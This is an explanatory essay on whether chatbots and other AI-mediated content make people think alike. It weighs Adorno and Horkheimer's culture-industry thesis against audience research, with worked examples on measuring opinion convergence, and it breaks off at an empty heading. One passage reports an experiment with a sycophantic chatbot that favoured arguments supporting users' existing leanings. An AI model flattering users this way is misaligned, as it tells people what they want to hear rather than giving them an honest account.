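# Does AI-mediated content make people think alike? The culture-industry thesis and the evidence

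## What can become alike, and how it is measured

AI-mediated content is text, images or answers that an AI system has written, edited, suggested or selected before a person sees them. Examples include a chatbot's reply, an email polished by software, a suggested response to a message and a news feed ordered by an algorithm. Much of this content now comes from language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to produce new text. As more people read, write and look things up through these systems, researchers have begun to ask whether people are becoming more alike. In the 1940s, the German philosophers Theodor Adorno and Max Horkheimer raised a similar concern, arguing that industrially produced culture makes people think alike.

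Scholars of communication use the narrower term "AI-mediated communication". In their 2020 paper of that name, Hancock, Naaman and Levy defined it as communication between people in which a computer program alters, extends or writes messages for one of them. They excluded voice assistants such as Siri, which represent nobody, and the ranking of posts on Facebook, which they thought would make the field too large to study. Those exclusions make sense for studying conversation, but they would remove too much for a question about opinion, since people now take questions directly to chatbots, and ranking affects which views they come across.

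ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). The true number of people is probably lower, because someone who has several accounts or clears their browser's cookies can be counted more than once, as Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) explains. Surveys avoid this double counting. In February 2026, 13% of 5,119 US adults said they get news from chatbots, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026). A chart from the same survey, Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026), puts daily users at 24% and non-users at 51%.

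### Three kinds of sameness

The complaint that AI makes everything the same may mean that models' outputs are alike, that people's writing is becoming alike, or that people's opinions are. These claims are easy to confuse because a plausible story links them. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) tell most of it in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*. A language model predicts the next word, which favours common phrasings and ideas. People who rely on the model adopt these in their own writing and thinking, and the result flows back into public language. Where models then learn from that language, the process becomes a feedback loop. The review treats language, perspective and reasoning as parts of one homogenising effect. The story may be right, but each link needs its own evidence, because people's writing might not converge even if models'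 outputs are alike, and their opinions might not converge even if their writing does.

Output homogeneity is the similarity among responses from one or more models to the same request. Researchers can measure it by sending the request many times and scoring how much the answers overlap. This score should be compared with how much people differ on the same task, since people also give identical answers to some requests, such as naming the capital of France. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) measures agreement between models relative to human disagreement and finds the models closer to one another than human readers are to one another.

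Uniform AI outputs need not make people's writing uniform, because readers can ignore a phrase, or pick it up and later drop it. The best-known case is "delve", which early versions of OpenAI's GPT models strongly favoured. People began to use the word more after ChatGPT came out, but its use then fell back in several categories of podcast. *When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic* (2026) suggests this happened because a conspicuous word can come to make its user sound like a machine.

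The same paper distinguishes diffusion, in which a form becomes more frequent, from convergence, in which competing forms become less evenly distributed. If writers choose "examine" 60% of the time, "explore" 35% and "delve" 5%, and chatbots then raise "delve" to 20% at the expense of "examine", then "delve" has spread but the writers' choices have become more varied. To show that people write more alike, a measure therefore has to compare writers with each other rather than count one word.

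Writing can also converge while ideas do not. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, studied code submitted to contests on Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions, between 2019 and mid-2026. One measure compared the literal text of the submissions, and another used a model that represents each program by its purpose and approach. The text of the submissions grew more alike, but Burtch found no evidence that the approaches did. Code differs from political writing, but something similar could happen there. If two residents used the same chatbot to edit letters to their council, one for a bypass and one against it, the letters could sound alike and still make opposite demands.

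Opinions can become more alike even when people receive different content. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave each of 1,500 participants ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or whether to support a public policy. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot before deciding. The chatbot was sycophantic, meaning that it tended to agree with users, flatter them or supply arguments for the view they already held. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the user's leaning than one that opposed it. People who leaned opposite ways therefore got advice with opposite slants, yet the chats narrowed the gap between their decisions by 0.22 standard deviations relative to no chat. Many of the decisions were economic, and some had a correct answer, so the result does not carry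 over directly to political or moral conviction. It does show that analyzing the text alone is not enough to determine its effect on users.

### Shift and spread

Researchers usually measure opinions by asking people to place themselves on a scale. For example, five people might rate a proposal to strengthen a local dam from 0 (complete opposition) to 10 (complete support). If they score 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, their mean is 5. Opinion spread is how far apart the scores lie. Researchers usually measure it with the standard deviation, which is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. Here the distances are 3, 1, 0, 1 and 3, and their squares average 4, so the standard deviation is 2.

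If all five people move up one point, the mean rises to 6 but the standard deviation stays at 2. Everyone has changed their mind, but they disagree as much as before. If each person instead moves a quarter of the way from their own score towards 7, the scores become 3.25, 4.75, 5.5, 6.25 and 7.75. The mean rises only to 5.5, but the standard deviation falls to 1.5. A change in the average is called a mean shift, while any narrowing of the spread, whatever its cause, is called convergence.

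The second case follows a simple rule:

new opinion = (1 − w) × old opinion + w × target

Here w is the weight that a person gives to the target, from 0 (no movement) to 1 (complete adoption). In the example, w is a quarter and the target is 7. If everyone follows the rule with the same w and the same target, the mean becomes (1 − w) times the old mean plus w times the target. The target cancels out when this new mean is subtracted from a person's new opinion, so each person's distance from the mean becomes (1 − w) times what it was. The standard deviation is therefore also multiplied by (1 − w), wherever the target lies on the scale.

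The mean, by contrast, moves by w times the distance between the target and the old mean. With a target of 5, the mean would not move but the spread would still fall from 2 to 1.5, so an experiment that compared only averages would find no effect.

The reverse error is the more tempting one. A typical persuasion experiment compares the average answer of people who read an AI's text with the average of people who did not, and reports that the text shifts opinion by, say, half a point. Very different changes fit that finding:

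| What happens | Scores | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2, 4, 5, 6, 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Everyone moves up half a point | 2.5, 4.5, 5.5, 6.5, 8.5 | 5.5 | 2 |
| Everyone moves a quarter of the way to 7 | 3.25, 4.75, 5.5, 6.25, 7.75 | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| Only the two supporters move, towards 10 | 2, 4, 5, 7, 9.5 | 5.5 | 2.6 |

The average shift is the same in all three cases, but disagreement is unchanged in one, falls by a quarter in another and grows by more than a quarter in the third. A study that reports only the average shift therefore does not show convergence. The bottom row also shows a limit of the shared-target rule. Everyone has the same target, but the two supporters give it weight and the other three give it none, so the group ends up further apart.

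People meet AI-mediated content daily, so its influence may be repeated. If the five went through four rounds of moving a quarter of the way to 7, their standard deviation would be about 0.6, and with enough rounds it would approach zero. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, apply the same averaging rule to writing style and show how much the result depends on one assumption. If every author adapts to an identical target, differences between authors shrink exponentially towards zero. If each author also keeps a preferred style, and is pulled towards a blend of that style and the model's, the differences shrink to a lower level and stop there. In the dam example, if each person's blend is half their original score and half the 7, the five settle at 4.5, 5.5, 6, 6.5 and 7.5, and the standard deviation stays at 1 however many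 more rounds follow.

Thejaswi and colleagues also let the model learn from the writers it has influenced. This feedback shifts the common norm, but it leaves the final differences between writers unchanged if they all conform to the same degree. The result comes from a mathematical model of style, illustrated with synthetic simulations, and whether real opinions behave this way has to be tested empirically.

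Some researchers measure the gap between groups instead of the standard deviation. Conlon and Schwardmann, for example, use the difference between the average choice of people who at first leaned one way and that of people who leaned the other. Among the five, the two doubters average 3 and the two supporters 7, a gap of 4, and the pull towards 7 narrows it to 3. The two measures agree in this case, but not always. If the doubters moved from 2 and 4 to 1 and 6, and the supporters from 6 and 8 to 4 and 9, the gap would again narrow to 3, but the standard deviation of the whole group would rise to 2.6. Studies that seem to conflict over whether AI brings people together may therefore have measured different things.

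### Homogenisation and mere convergence

Even a clear fall in the spread of people's views does not show what caused it. Homogenisation is convergence caused by the uniform supply of content itself, whether or not there are good reasons for the view people converge on. Mere convergence has another cause, such as shared evidence, a common event or a change in who is being measured.

Suppose engineers inspect the dam and find cracks. The five residents hear about it from different newspapers and neighbours, and each moves a quarter of the way to 7. This is convergence but not homogenisation, because the cracks explain the change. Now suppose there is no new evidence, but all five ask the same chatbot about the dam, and its near-identical answers move them by the same amounts. This is homogenisation, although the scores are the same as in the first case. It is harder to classify a case in which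 the engineers find cracks and all five residents learn of them from the chatbot. That depends on whether the residents would have drawn equally close if they had met the same evidence through varied sources. The spread can also fall without anyone changing their mind. If the resident at 2 doesn't answer the second survey, the standard deviation of the remaining four is 1.5.

On this definition, "homogenisation" describes a cause and can be good or bad, although the word sounds negative. A chatbot that corrected a common medical error in the same words for everyone might homogenise opinion and do good. Thejaswi and colleagues similarly allow that shared conventions of style can make writing clearer and easier to assess.

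There are four main positions on what AI-mediated content does to opinion. Adorno and Horkheimer's thesis, applied to AI, predicts that a few large suppliers will produce standardised content whose surface variety hides its sameness, and that audiences will come to think alike. Theorists who see audiences as active reply that people interpret, adapt or reject what they are given, so uniform content can leave opinions as varied as before. Others hold that shared facts and ordinary contact between people can bring opinions together without a culture industry. A fourth group expects AI to drive opinions apart, arguing that a system that adapts to each user pulls different people towards different views.

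## Adorno and Horkheimer's claim that mass culture produces sameness of thought

Adorno and Horkheimer (1944) set out their thesis in *The Culture Industry*, a chapter of *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, which they wrote in Los Angeles as exiles from Nazi Germany and published in Amsterdam in 1947. Their drafts used the phrase "mass culture", but Adorno explained in *Culture Industry Reconsidered* (1963) that they dropped it because it suggested a culture that rises spontaneously from ordinary people. They used "culture industry" to mean the films, radio programmes, magazines and songs that companies plan for mass consumption.

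### From ownership to compliance

Adorno and Horkheimer argued that culture now "impresses the same stamp on everything", rejecting the view of some sociologists of the time that the decline of religion and the growth of specialised work had thrown culture into chaos. They began their explanation with ownership. The most powerful broadcaster depended on the electrical industry, the film business depended on the banks, and the companies were so closely tied that the boundaries between them hardly mattered. Executives also shared a determination not to make anything that departed from their own rules or their picture of the customer.

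The film and broadcasting companies attributed the sameness to demand. Millions of people wanted films and broadcasts, they argued, so a few production centres had to supply identical goods to many places, and the standards reflected what customers wanted. Adorno and Horkheimer replied that this explanation leaves out who controls the technology. They argued that the companies help to form the wants they claim to serve, so a film's popularity cannot show that the public would have picked it from a wider range. If Adorno and Horkheimer are right, ticket sales and audience figures are poor evidence of what people would choose for themselves.

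The products follow a few patterns. Studios distrust a script unless it is backed by a bestseller. Details such as the hero's brief disgrace or the male star's defiance of a spoilt heiress fit into any plot, and as soon as a film begins the audience can tell who will be rewarded, punished or forgotten. Adorno and Horkheimer thought that the varieties companies offer served mainly to sort customers. Market researchers divide the public by income, companies make expensive and cheap films and magazines to match, and each person is supposed to choose the product meant for their type. Adorno and Horkheimer compared these products to cars, writing that any child interested in the subject can see that Chrysler and General Motors sell much the same thing.

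Adorno and Horkheimer's claim about thought rests on an idea from Immanuel Kant, the 18th-century philosopher. Kant held that the mind orders what the senses deliver by fitting it to general concepts. Adorno and Horkheimer claimed that the culture industry now does this "schematising" for its customers. They argued that a sound film demands quick and alert viewing, but anyone who stops to think will miss the next scene, and viewers have learned from earlier films how to react. On this view, audiences come to share mainly a way of sorting the world, and only secondarily a set of opinions. Two people might argue over whether the hero of a film deserved his promotion while both assume that talented people generally get promoted. A survey about the hero would show their disagreement but miss the assumption they share.

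Adorno and Horkheimer argued that amusement also reconciles people to their lives. Workers seek it to escape mechanical work and to regain the strength to go back. Because they want pleasure that takes no effort, they get entertainment that follows familiar patterns, much like their jobs. In Adorno and Horkheimer's view, watching Donald Duck take a beating teaches viewers to accept their own. They compared the audience to a diner who has to be satisfied with the menu, because the promised escape never arrives.

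The chapter ends by claiming that consumers feel compelled to buy and use the products "even though they see through them". Pointing out the deception would therefore change little. To explain this pressure, Adorno and Horkheimer drew on Alexis de Tocqueville, who had studied American democracy a century earlier. Tocqueville wrote that a modern ruler lets dissenters keep their lives and property but makes them strangers among their neighbours. They argued that in the culture industry, people who will not conform lose their livelihood, while companies make room for those who rebel in small ways. The film director Orson Welles could break the rules of the trade because everyone treated his departures as calculated exceptions, which made the rules look more valid.

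The chapter gives many examples of cultural products but almost no evidence about audiences. Adorno and Horkheimer thought they didn't need such evidence because they believed an observer could infer the social effect from any film or broadcast. This is the weakest part of their argument, since uniform films may leave viewers with varied opinions.

### Standardisation and pseudo-individualisation

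Adorno's *On Popular Music* (1941) had already explained in detail how products can be alike yet seem different. The best-known rule of the popular song, he wrote, gives the chorus 32 bars and limits its range to one octave and one note. Songs come in stock types, such as the lament for a lost girl, and each part begins and ends on familiar harmonies, so anything unusual in between has no consequences. The opening of one chorus could be swapped for that of countless others without loss. In Beethoven's "Appassionata" sonata, by contrast, the return of the opening material draws its force from the outburst before it, and that force would be lost if a pianist started there. Adorno did not think the difference was one of complexity, since he considered the early Viennese classics rhythmically simpler than an ordinary jazz arrangement.

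Adorno thought that songs became standardised through competition, as hundreds of writers imitated each successful song. Large companies then froze the resulting patterns by refusing to promote anything else, so the public could no longer escape patterns that had begun with what it liked. He did not blame factory production, because composers still worked by hand and ignoring the patterns would have cost nothing extra.

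Publishers wanted a song that was basically the same as every other hit but had a distinguishing feature, because a song that only repeated the pattern would be forgotten and would not sell. Adorno called the result pseudo-individualisation, by which he meant giving mass production "the halo of free choice" on the basis of standardisation itself. His main example was jazz solos, which musicians seemed to invent on the spot, but the fixed harmony and metre left so few options that the solos became stock phrases. Labels gave a similar impression of choice. Fans chose between "swing" and "sweet" music, or between the bandleaders Benny Goodman and Guy Lombardo, as if filling in a multiple-choice questionnaire, though Adorno considered the material fundamentally identical.

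Some listeners will hear it differently. *Culture Industry, Subjectivity, and Domination*, a sympathetic account of Adorno's American years, grants that Adorno's writing on jazz and cinema contains misjudgements. More generally, someone who doesn't know a style hears little but its sameness, while an enthusiast notices differences that matter, and the theory gives no neutral way to decide between them.

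Adorno argued that the variety hides a control that listeners would resist if they saw it, yet he and Horkheimer also held that people see through the products. He reconciled the two claims by arguing that the disguise is thin and that listeners work to maintain it. He wrote at length about "jitterbugs", young fans who danced frenziedly to swing. He thought they forced their own enthusiasm, could switch it off at will, and turned on anyone who pointed out that companies were manipulating them, because dependence is humiliating to admit. This gave him some hope, since people who need willpower to like a song might use it to stop. But the explanation fits almost any behaviour, because both delight and mockery count as signs of submission.

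Adorno did suggest a direct test in a footnote. Researchers could film jitterbugs while recording the music and see whether the dancers moved to the syncopations they claimed to be crazy about or only to the basic beat. If they moved only to the beat, the variety in the music would have very little effect on them.

He explained passing fashions similarly. He thought people laugh at the hits of a few years ago because they had felt pressed to like them, and they take revenge once the pressure has moved on to something new. The idea could apply to "delve", which chatbots popularised and many speakers later dropped. Those speakers may look independent, but if they then took up the next phrase that chatbots favour, they would still be following the chatbots. Counting one word would not reveal this.

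### The quarrel over measurement

Adorno developed these ideas while working for Paul Lazarsfeld, who wanted to measure such things. Lazarsfeld, who had trained in mathematics (Sills, 1987, *Paul F. Lazarsfeld*), led the Princeton Radio Research Project in the late 1930s with funding from the Rockefeller Foundation. In 1938 he hired Adorno to run the project's study of music.

Adorno and Lazarsfeld soon disagreed about what counts as evidence. According to *Culture Industry, Subjectivity, and Domination*, the project investigated taste by having listeners press a button to show whether they liked a song. Lazarsfeld also wanted a classification of listeners, but he found the types Adorno offered, such as the person who weeps at music because it releases hidden desires, too abstract and without empirical support. Adorno came to think that a mind bent on measuring would miss culture. Pooley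 (2021), in *Data dependencies and funding prospects*, adds a less philosophical cause for the break. The music study ended after criticism from the radio industry, and Pooley attributes its end to Adorno's critical questions.

Lazarsfeld gave a generous account of the dispute in *Remarks on Administrative and Critical Communications Research* (1941). He called his own work administrative research, in which a researcher helps an agency sell goods or explain a policy by finding out who is listening, what they prefer and what effect a programme has. Critical research, which he associated with Horkheimer, studies what the media do to people in society as a whole, whatever the broadcasters intend. Lazarsfeld thought administrative researchers needed some of this because it would prompt them to ask which ideas never reach the public, a question they can't answer by studying the effects of programmes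 that were broadcast.

Lazarsfeld also identified the main weakness of critical research. Critical researchers start with a theory that society is moving towards a "promotional culture", in which everything becomes something to sell. They go on refining the theory, but he noted that it is "taken for granted prior to any special study". In each study, they then examine how some film or song expresses and reinforces the trend. Researchers who work this way will find illustrations of the theory everywhere and are unlikely to find a counterexample.

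In the same article, Lazarsfeld gave a reason for caution, though he aimed it at sponsors who preferred a good guess to a survey. He argued that honest speculation usually produces several conclusions that cannot all be true. He reported, for example, that the characteristics that distinguish one party's supporters from another's also predict quite well how undecided people will vote. Yet it seems like common sense that people who make up their minds during an election campaign respond to different influences from those with settled party loyalties.

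In *A Social Critique of Radio Music*, Adorno (1945) argued that researchers who ask people what they like treat the answer as a starting point, when it may be the effect they should be explaining. He had read fan mail sent to an educational station in the rural Midwest that broadcast classical music. The letters were enthusiastic and almost identical. Their writers praised the programme for widening their musical horizons, complained about "trashy jazz" and asked for more, but none of them mentioned a particular piece. Often they repeated the announcer's phrases. A survey would have counted the writers as satisfied listeners who were learning to love great music.

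Adorno also described an experiment in which high-school boys believed that the songs played most often on the radio were the most popular, and that the most popular songs were the ones they themselves liked. He concluded that the boys followed what they believed was the majority taste and so helped to create it. He rejected the alternative explanation, that stations play what people enjoy, because another part of the research had found that music publishers' interests, not listeners' responses, determined which songs got heavy airplay.

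Adorno was right to look for a cause of exposure other than the listeners' own taste. But publishers have every reason to push songs they expect people to like, so taste could still affect exposure. The letters are weaker evidence, because people who write to a radio station are a small and keen minority, and fan letters tend to sound alike anyway. Adorno did not compare the letters with ones from people who had not heard the announcer.

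Adorno concluded from cases like these that researchers must try to understand listeners "better than they understand themselves". This places great trust in the researcher. As a safeguard, he proposed musical analysis, which he argued can show in technical terms that sweet and swing are essentially the same. That may be so, but such analysis can only check claims about the songs and can't show how they affect listeners.

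Adorno's suspicion of questionnaires still has one use. He liked to tell of a young colleague at the project who asked him whether he was an extrovert or an introvert, which he took as a sign that she already thought in survey categories. Anyone who measures opinion on a scale from 0 to 10 has a similar problem. Two people may both rate a plan to strengthen a dam at 5, one because they know nothing about it and the other because they think its costs and benefits balance, so the scale records an agreement that does not exist.

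### The royal wedding

Adorno held the thesis for the rest of his life but became more careful about the evidence for it. In *Culture Industry Reconsidered* he admitted that research had not yet produced an "airtight case" that particular products harmed the mind. He thought an imaginative experiment could produce one and that, since "steady drops hollow the stone", nobody should doubt the cumulative effect in the meantime.

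The same essay gives Adorno's most exact description of the conformity he had in mind. In his account, people learn to conform "without instruction as to what", and so end up agreeing with whatever exists and with what they suppose everyone else thinks. The content itself can be sound and harmless, as when a newspaper astrologer urges readers to drive carefully on a certain day. Adorno worried that readers might come to feel that this advice, which is sensible every day, needs the approval of the stars.

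In 1966 Princess Beatrix of the Netherlands married Claus von Amsberg, a German diplomat, and the German media covered the wedding extensively. Researchers at the Institute for Social Research in Frankfurt interviewed members of the public about it, and the findings surprised Adorno. He discussed them in *Free Time*, a radio lecture that EconoSpeak's *Politics as a Hobby* (2022) dates to 25 May 1969, two and a half months before he died.

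Adorno and his colleagues had expected people to take the wedding as seriously as journalists did, and to exaggerate the importance of famous individuals compared with social forces. People's immediate reactions fit this expectation, since they had enjoyed the wedding as a unique occasion. But when interviewers asked control questions about its political significance, many of those who had watched breathlessly judged its importance realistically and critically.

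Adorno called this a split consciousness and admitted that his expectations had been too simple. He now thought that people consume what the culture industry offers with a kind of reservation, and perhaps do not quite believe in it. He also thought their real interests were still strong enough, within certain limits, to resist being wholly absorbed. He saw in this a chance of *Mündigkeit*, the maturity to think for oneself.

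In 1969 Adorno took people's doubts about mass culture as evidence that the culture industry had not succeeded. This was a real concession, but a smaller one than it may appear, because he had held since the early 1940s that people partly see through mass culture. He had earlier thought these doubts had little effect, since people complied anyway, although he had allowed that jitterbugs might some day rebel. The 1969 evidence was also weak. The institute had postponed the full analysis, and Adorno relied on a passing inspection and chose not to give the proportion of sceptics. Some people may have turned critical only because an interviewer had brought up politics.

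The study's design is more useful than its result. If the researchers had asked only about immediate reactions, they would have confirmed the thesis, and if they had asked only about political importance, they might have dismissed it. The findings of a chatbot study could also depend on the questions asked, since users may call an answer convincing just after reading it but judge it quite differently when asked what it leaves out.

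### Five predictions

None of these studies measured whether people's opinions had become more similar. To find out, researchers need predictions that could turn out to be wrong.

| Prediction | Findings that would support it | Findings that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| People converge on what a common supplier provides | Opinion spread falls among people who share a supplier, and they move towards its content | Users remain as far apart as similar people who do not use it |
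| They do so whether or not it is true | False or arbitrary claims draw people together as much as true ones | People converge on true claims and reject false ones |
| Surface variety hides sameness | Answers vary in tone and wording but hardly in substance, and users believe theirs are personal | Substance varies as much as wording, or users easily spot the sameness |
| The shared view affirms the existing order | Users move towards present arrangements, whatever those happen to be in their country | Users move towards reform as often as away from it |
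| The capacity to imagine alternatives weakens | After long use, people working alone think of fewer and more similar options | They think of as many options as before, or more |

The first of these needs a comparison group, but Adorno described the culture industry as a system "almost without a gap", which leaves nobody outside it. Comparing suppliers would not help either if Warner Brothers and Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer make the same films. A comparison group is easier to find for AI, at least for now, because about half of the US adults in Pew's survey did not use chatbots. These people still read what others have written with AI, so comparing them with users may understate the effect.

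When suppliers' chatbots favour different answers, comparing their users can reveal the suppliers' influence. Suppose that two groups of residents start with the same opinions of the dam, scoring 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8. One group asks a chatbot that favours a score of 7, the other asks a chatbot that favours 3, and everybody moves a quarter of the way towards their chatbot's score. The standard deviation falls from 2 to 1.5 within each group and to about 1.6 in the town as a whole, so opinions have converged. But the groups' averages, which both started at 5, are now 5.5 and 4.5. News about the dam that reached everyone would have moved both groups alike, so the gap comes from the difference between the suppliers' chatbots.

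For factual questions, researchers can easily test whether people converge regardless of truth. They can give some participants a correct figure and others a wrong one, then compare how much each group converges. Political and moral questions are harder because they usually have no agreed answer, but researchers can give two groups opposite recommendations with equally good arguments. If each group converges on its own recommendation, the merits of the view cannot explain why. Convergence on a true claim would not refute Adorno, as the example of the astrologer shows, but the thesis would be hard to reconcile with people reliably accepting true claims and rejecting false ones.

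The prediction about surface variety depends on what counts as surface. Adorno and Horkheimer thought the number of cylinders in a car was a trivial difference, but a driver who often tows a caravan might disagree. Unless researchers decide beforehand which differences matter, they can dismiss any variety they find as superficial. Once they have decided, evidence can readily contradict the prediction. In Burtch's study of programming contests, the text of the submissions grew more alike but the approaches did not, the reverse of what Adorno would lead one to expect.

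In *How to Look at Television*, Adorno gave a version of the claim about the existing order that researchers could test by counting. He observed that magazine stories often featured a woman who wanted to leave her husband or escape a dull provincial town, and that they regularly ended in favour of the conditions she wanted to leave. He remarked that this pattern should be studied quantitatively.

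Adorno's readings of hidden messages are much harder to check. In one television comedy, a young schoolteacher earns so little that she spends her time trying to get a free meal. Adorno took its lesson to be that someone so charming and witty need not mind a starvation wage. Another viewer could see it as a protest about teachers' pay. Adorno and Horkheimer also held that the industry makes room for mild dissent, and if a protest can count as support for the system, no programme could be evidence against the claim. Comparing countries would be a fairer test. If AI-mediated content leads people to accept the existing system, it should make users more favourable to rent control in countries that have it and less favourable in countries that don't.

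Adorno and Horkheimer's most serious charge, that mass culture weakens imagination, is also the hardest to investigate. In *Free Time*, Adorno argued that people can do so little with their leisure because society has stunted their imagination, and he traced much of the damage to early childhood. If he was right, an experiment that gives adults a chatbot for a few weeks would probably find no effect, and that result would be weak evidence against the theory. Comparing audiences across time is also difficult. In *A Social Critique of Radio Music*, he conceded that because radio had brought music to far more people, one could not readily compare its mass audience with the small elite that had listened before. Researchers would do better to follow the same people for years, periodically asking them to propose solutions to a problem without help.

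Part of the thesis makes no prediction. Adorno judged mass culture against an ideal of independent people who decide for themselves, and he believed that a better society was possible. Although data can show that people agree, and sometimes why, they cannot settle whether people's expressed wants are truly their own or whether people would want something else in a freer society.

### The thesis applied to AI

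The theory can be applied to media other than cinema and radio. *Culture Industry, Subjectivity, and Domination* presents it as a research programme on how technology and culture shape people's minds, and relates it to the role of social media in the rise of the far right. Language models are a natural next case, because a few companies supply answers to very large numbers of people, as the studios once supplied films. Since the models tend to produce common phrasings and ideas, their text can become standardised without any executive deciding that it should. Adorno allowed for this, since he thought that the patterns of popular songs began in imitation and that the industry's effects did not require conscious intent.

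The closest parallel is with "schematising". In *On Popular Music* Adorno wrote that the composition "hears for the listener", and he compared hit songs to the digests of books and articles then in fashion. An AI summary is also a digest. If a resident asks a chatbot to summarise a 200-page engineering report on a dam, the reply might be arranged under cost, safety and wildlife. The resident may disagree with every sentence and still think about the dam under those three headings, without wondering who owns the land downstream. If thousands of residents receive the same headings, they could remain as divided as before but all overlook the same question. Researchers who measured only the spread of opinions would miss this change, so they would also have to record which considerations people raise.

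Chatbots differ from the media Adorno and Horkheimer knew in that users can reply. Adorno and Horkheimer contrasted the telephone, which lets each person speak, with the radio, which turns everyone into a listener to identical programmes, and complained that "no machinery of rejoinder has been devised". Chatbot users can choose the subject, object to the answer and ask for the other side. Chatbots still resemble radio in that a single supplier may be at the other end of millions of conversations, and a user's objection reaches the supplier's system but not other users.

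Adorno would probably have doubted that users' questions are as free as they look. In *Free Time*, he used camping to illustrate how business takes over a real desire. Young people first slept outdoors to escape family life and convention, and the camping industry then sold them tents and camper vans. He wrote that the industry could not have created the longing, but it extended it and gave it back to people as a product. Suggested prompts might do something similar to curiosity. Researchers could look for this by checking whether users' questions become more alike over time, and whether users who see no suggestions ask a wider range of questions.

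Adorno and Horkheimer also blamed the sound film for leaving viewers no time to think, but a person reading a chatbot's reply can pause for as long as they like and check it against another source. Adorno's point that listening to songs takes no effort applies much better to written answers, because people who could check an answer may not bother. Finding out whether the thesis holds for AI requires knowing how often people check.

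The most important difference is that a chatbot writes its reply for one person. Adorno would have suspected pseudo-individualisation, in which a standard answer is given the user's name and preferred tone. Researchers could check this with his substitution test. They would take a chatbot's replies to a supporter and an opponent of the dam, remove the greetings and style, and see whether the arguments could be swapped. If each reply would serve the other person equally well, the replies are pseudo-individualised. The arguments in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment would not be interchangeable, because people who leaned opposite ways received arguments with opposite slants. Their decisions still moved closer together, so standard arguments cannot be the whole explanation.

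## The view that audiences do not absorb what they are given

Adorno and Horkheimer inferred what audiences think from what the studios made. Researchers who asked audiences directly repeatedly found that people interpreted and used the same film, programme or song in different ways. Their work supports the oldest reply to the culture-industry thesis, that uniform content need not produce uniform opinion.

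Some of the best evidence from film comes from the US Army, which showed recruits a series called *Why We Fight* during the Second World War to make them more willing to fight. *Experiments on Mass Communication* (Hovland, Lumsdaine and Sheffield, 1949) compared soldiers who had seen one of the films, *The Battle of Britain*, with similar soldiers who had not. The viewers knew far more about the air war, and some of their opinions about it had changed, but they were hardly more willing to fight. On some questions, though, the film's effect on opinion was larger after nine weeks than after five days, so studies that stop measuring early can miss part of an effect.

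Listeners can miss a song's message entirely. Robinson and Hirsch (1972) surveyed American teenagers about protest songs in the Top 40 and found that the teenagers could not describe the basic themes of songs they said they had heard. Someone who doesn't notice that a song is about a war is unlikely to take an opinion about the war from it. Adorno thought popular music depended on inattentive listening, but he expected inattention to make people compliant.

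### Friends, purposes and interpretations

Lazarsfeld, who had once employed Adorno, came to think that conversation mattered more than broadcasting. He, Berelson and Gaudet interviewed a panel of 600 voters in Erie County, Ohio, every month during the 1940 presidential campaign. *The People's Choice* (1944) reported that the campaign mostly strengthened intentions voters already had and converted fewer than one in ten. On an average day, more people discussed the election than heard a major speech or read about the campaign. The three suggested that ideas often travel in two steps, from the media to "opinion leaders" who follow the media closely, and then from these leaders to the people they talk to.

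Katz and Lazarsfeld (1955) examined this idea in *Personal Influence*. Interviewers asked about 800 women in Decatur, Illinois, what they had recently changed in their shopping, clothes, film-going and views on public affairs, and what had led them to do so. When the women had switched household brands, other people had influenced them more than advertisements had. The opinion leaders were ordinary acquaintances. Young single women tended to lead on fashion and films, and mothers of large families on groceries. On this account, people discuss a uniform broadcast with their friends, and it could leave a town divided into circles that agree among themselves but disagree with other circles.

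The Decatur evidence is weaker for political opinion, because the women remembered no personal contact behind more than half of their changes of mind on public affairs. Katz and Lazarsfeld also looked only at recent changes, so a medium that mainly kept people's views as they were would have appeared to have no effect. The sociologist Todd Gitlin made the best-known attack on this tradition in 1978, when he called it the field's "dominant paradigm". *Unseeing propaganda*, an essay on the history of communication research, argues that the belief in limited effects drew scholars away from studying who owns the media and the consequences of that ownership.

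Herta Herzog, another member of Lazarsfeld's radio project, asked what people wanted from the media. For *On Borrowed Experience* (1941), she interviewed a hundred women in New York about the daytime radio serials they followed. Some enjoyed a good cry, some imagined themselves into a happier life, and some listened for advice about husbands and children. Katz later promoted this approach, known as uses-and-gratifications research, as a way to study what people do with the media instead of what the media do to them.

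In their 1974 summary of the field, Katz, Blumler and Gurevitch assumed that people choose media to meet their needs and can report what those needs are. Adorno would have rejected this, because he thought the industry had helped to form the needs. Herzog's interviews also support the audience view less than they seem to. A woman who listens for a good cry may forget the plot, but one who listens for advice wants to absorb it. A listener's reasons can therefore make a programme more or less influential.

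In *Encoding/Decoding*, first written in 1973, the cultural theorist Stuart Hall explained how people can understand a message perfectly and still not accept it. He imagined a television news report that the country must hold down wages to stop inflation. One worker accepts the report as the broadcaster meant it. Another negotiates with it, agreeing that everyone should take less in the national interest but still striking for better pay at his own factory. A third opposes it, hearing "class interest" whenever the report mentions the national interest.

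David Morley tested Hall's scheme in *The 'Nationwide' Audience* (1980) by showing episodes of a BBC current affairs programme to 29 small groups. Bank managers and apprentices mostly accepted the programme's outlook, while shop stewards opposed it and black students found it irrelevant to them. The apprentices and shop stewards were both working class, so class alone did not explain how people understood the programme. The groups were too few and too small to show how common each response was in the country.

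Hall was critical of the media, and *Cultural Studies of Stuart Hall*, a textbook chapter, describes his field as a critique holding that mass media "manufacture consent for dominant ideologies". He also thought that broadcasters build a preferred meaning into a programme, so viewers cannot interpret it however they like. The negotiating worker, for instance, accepts the general rule and only claims an exception. His reserve is rather like the one Adorno found among viewers of the royal wedding. If researchers asked the worker whether the country should hold down wages, they would record agreement with the news, but if they asked about his own wages, they would record dissent.

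### Record companies and hit songs

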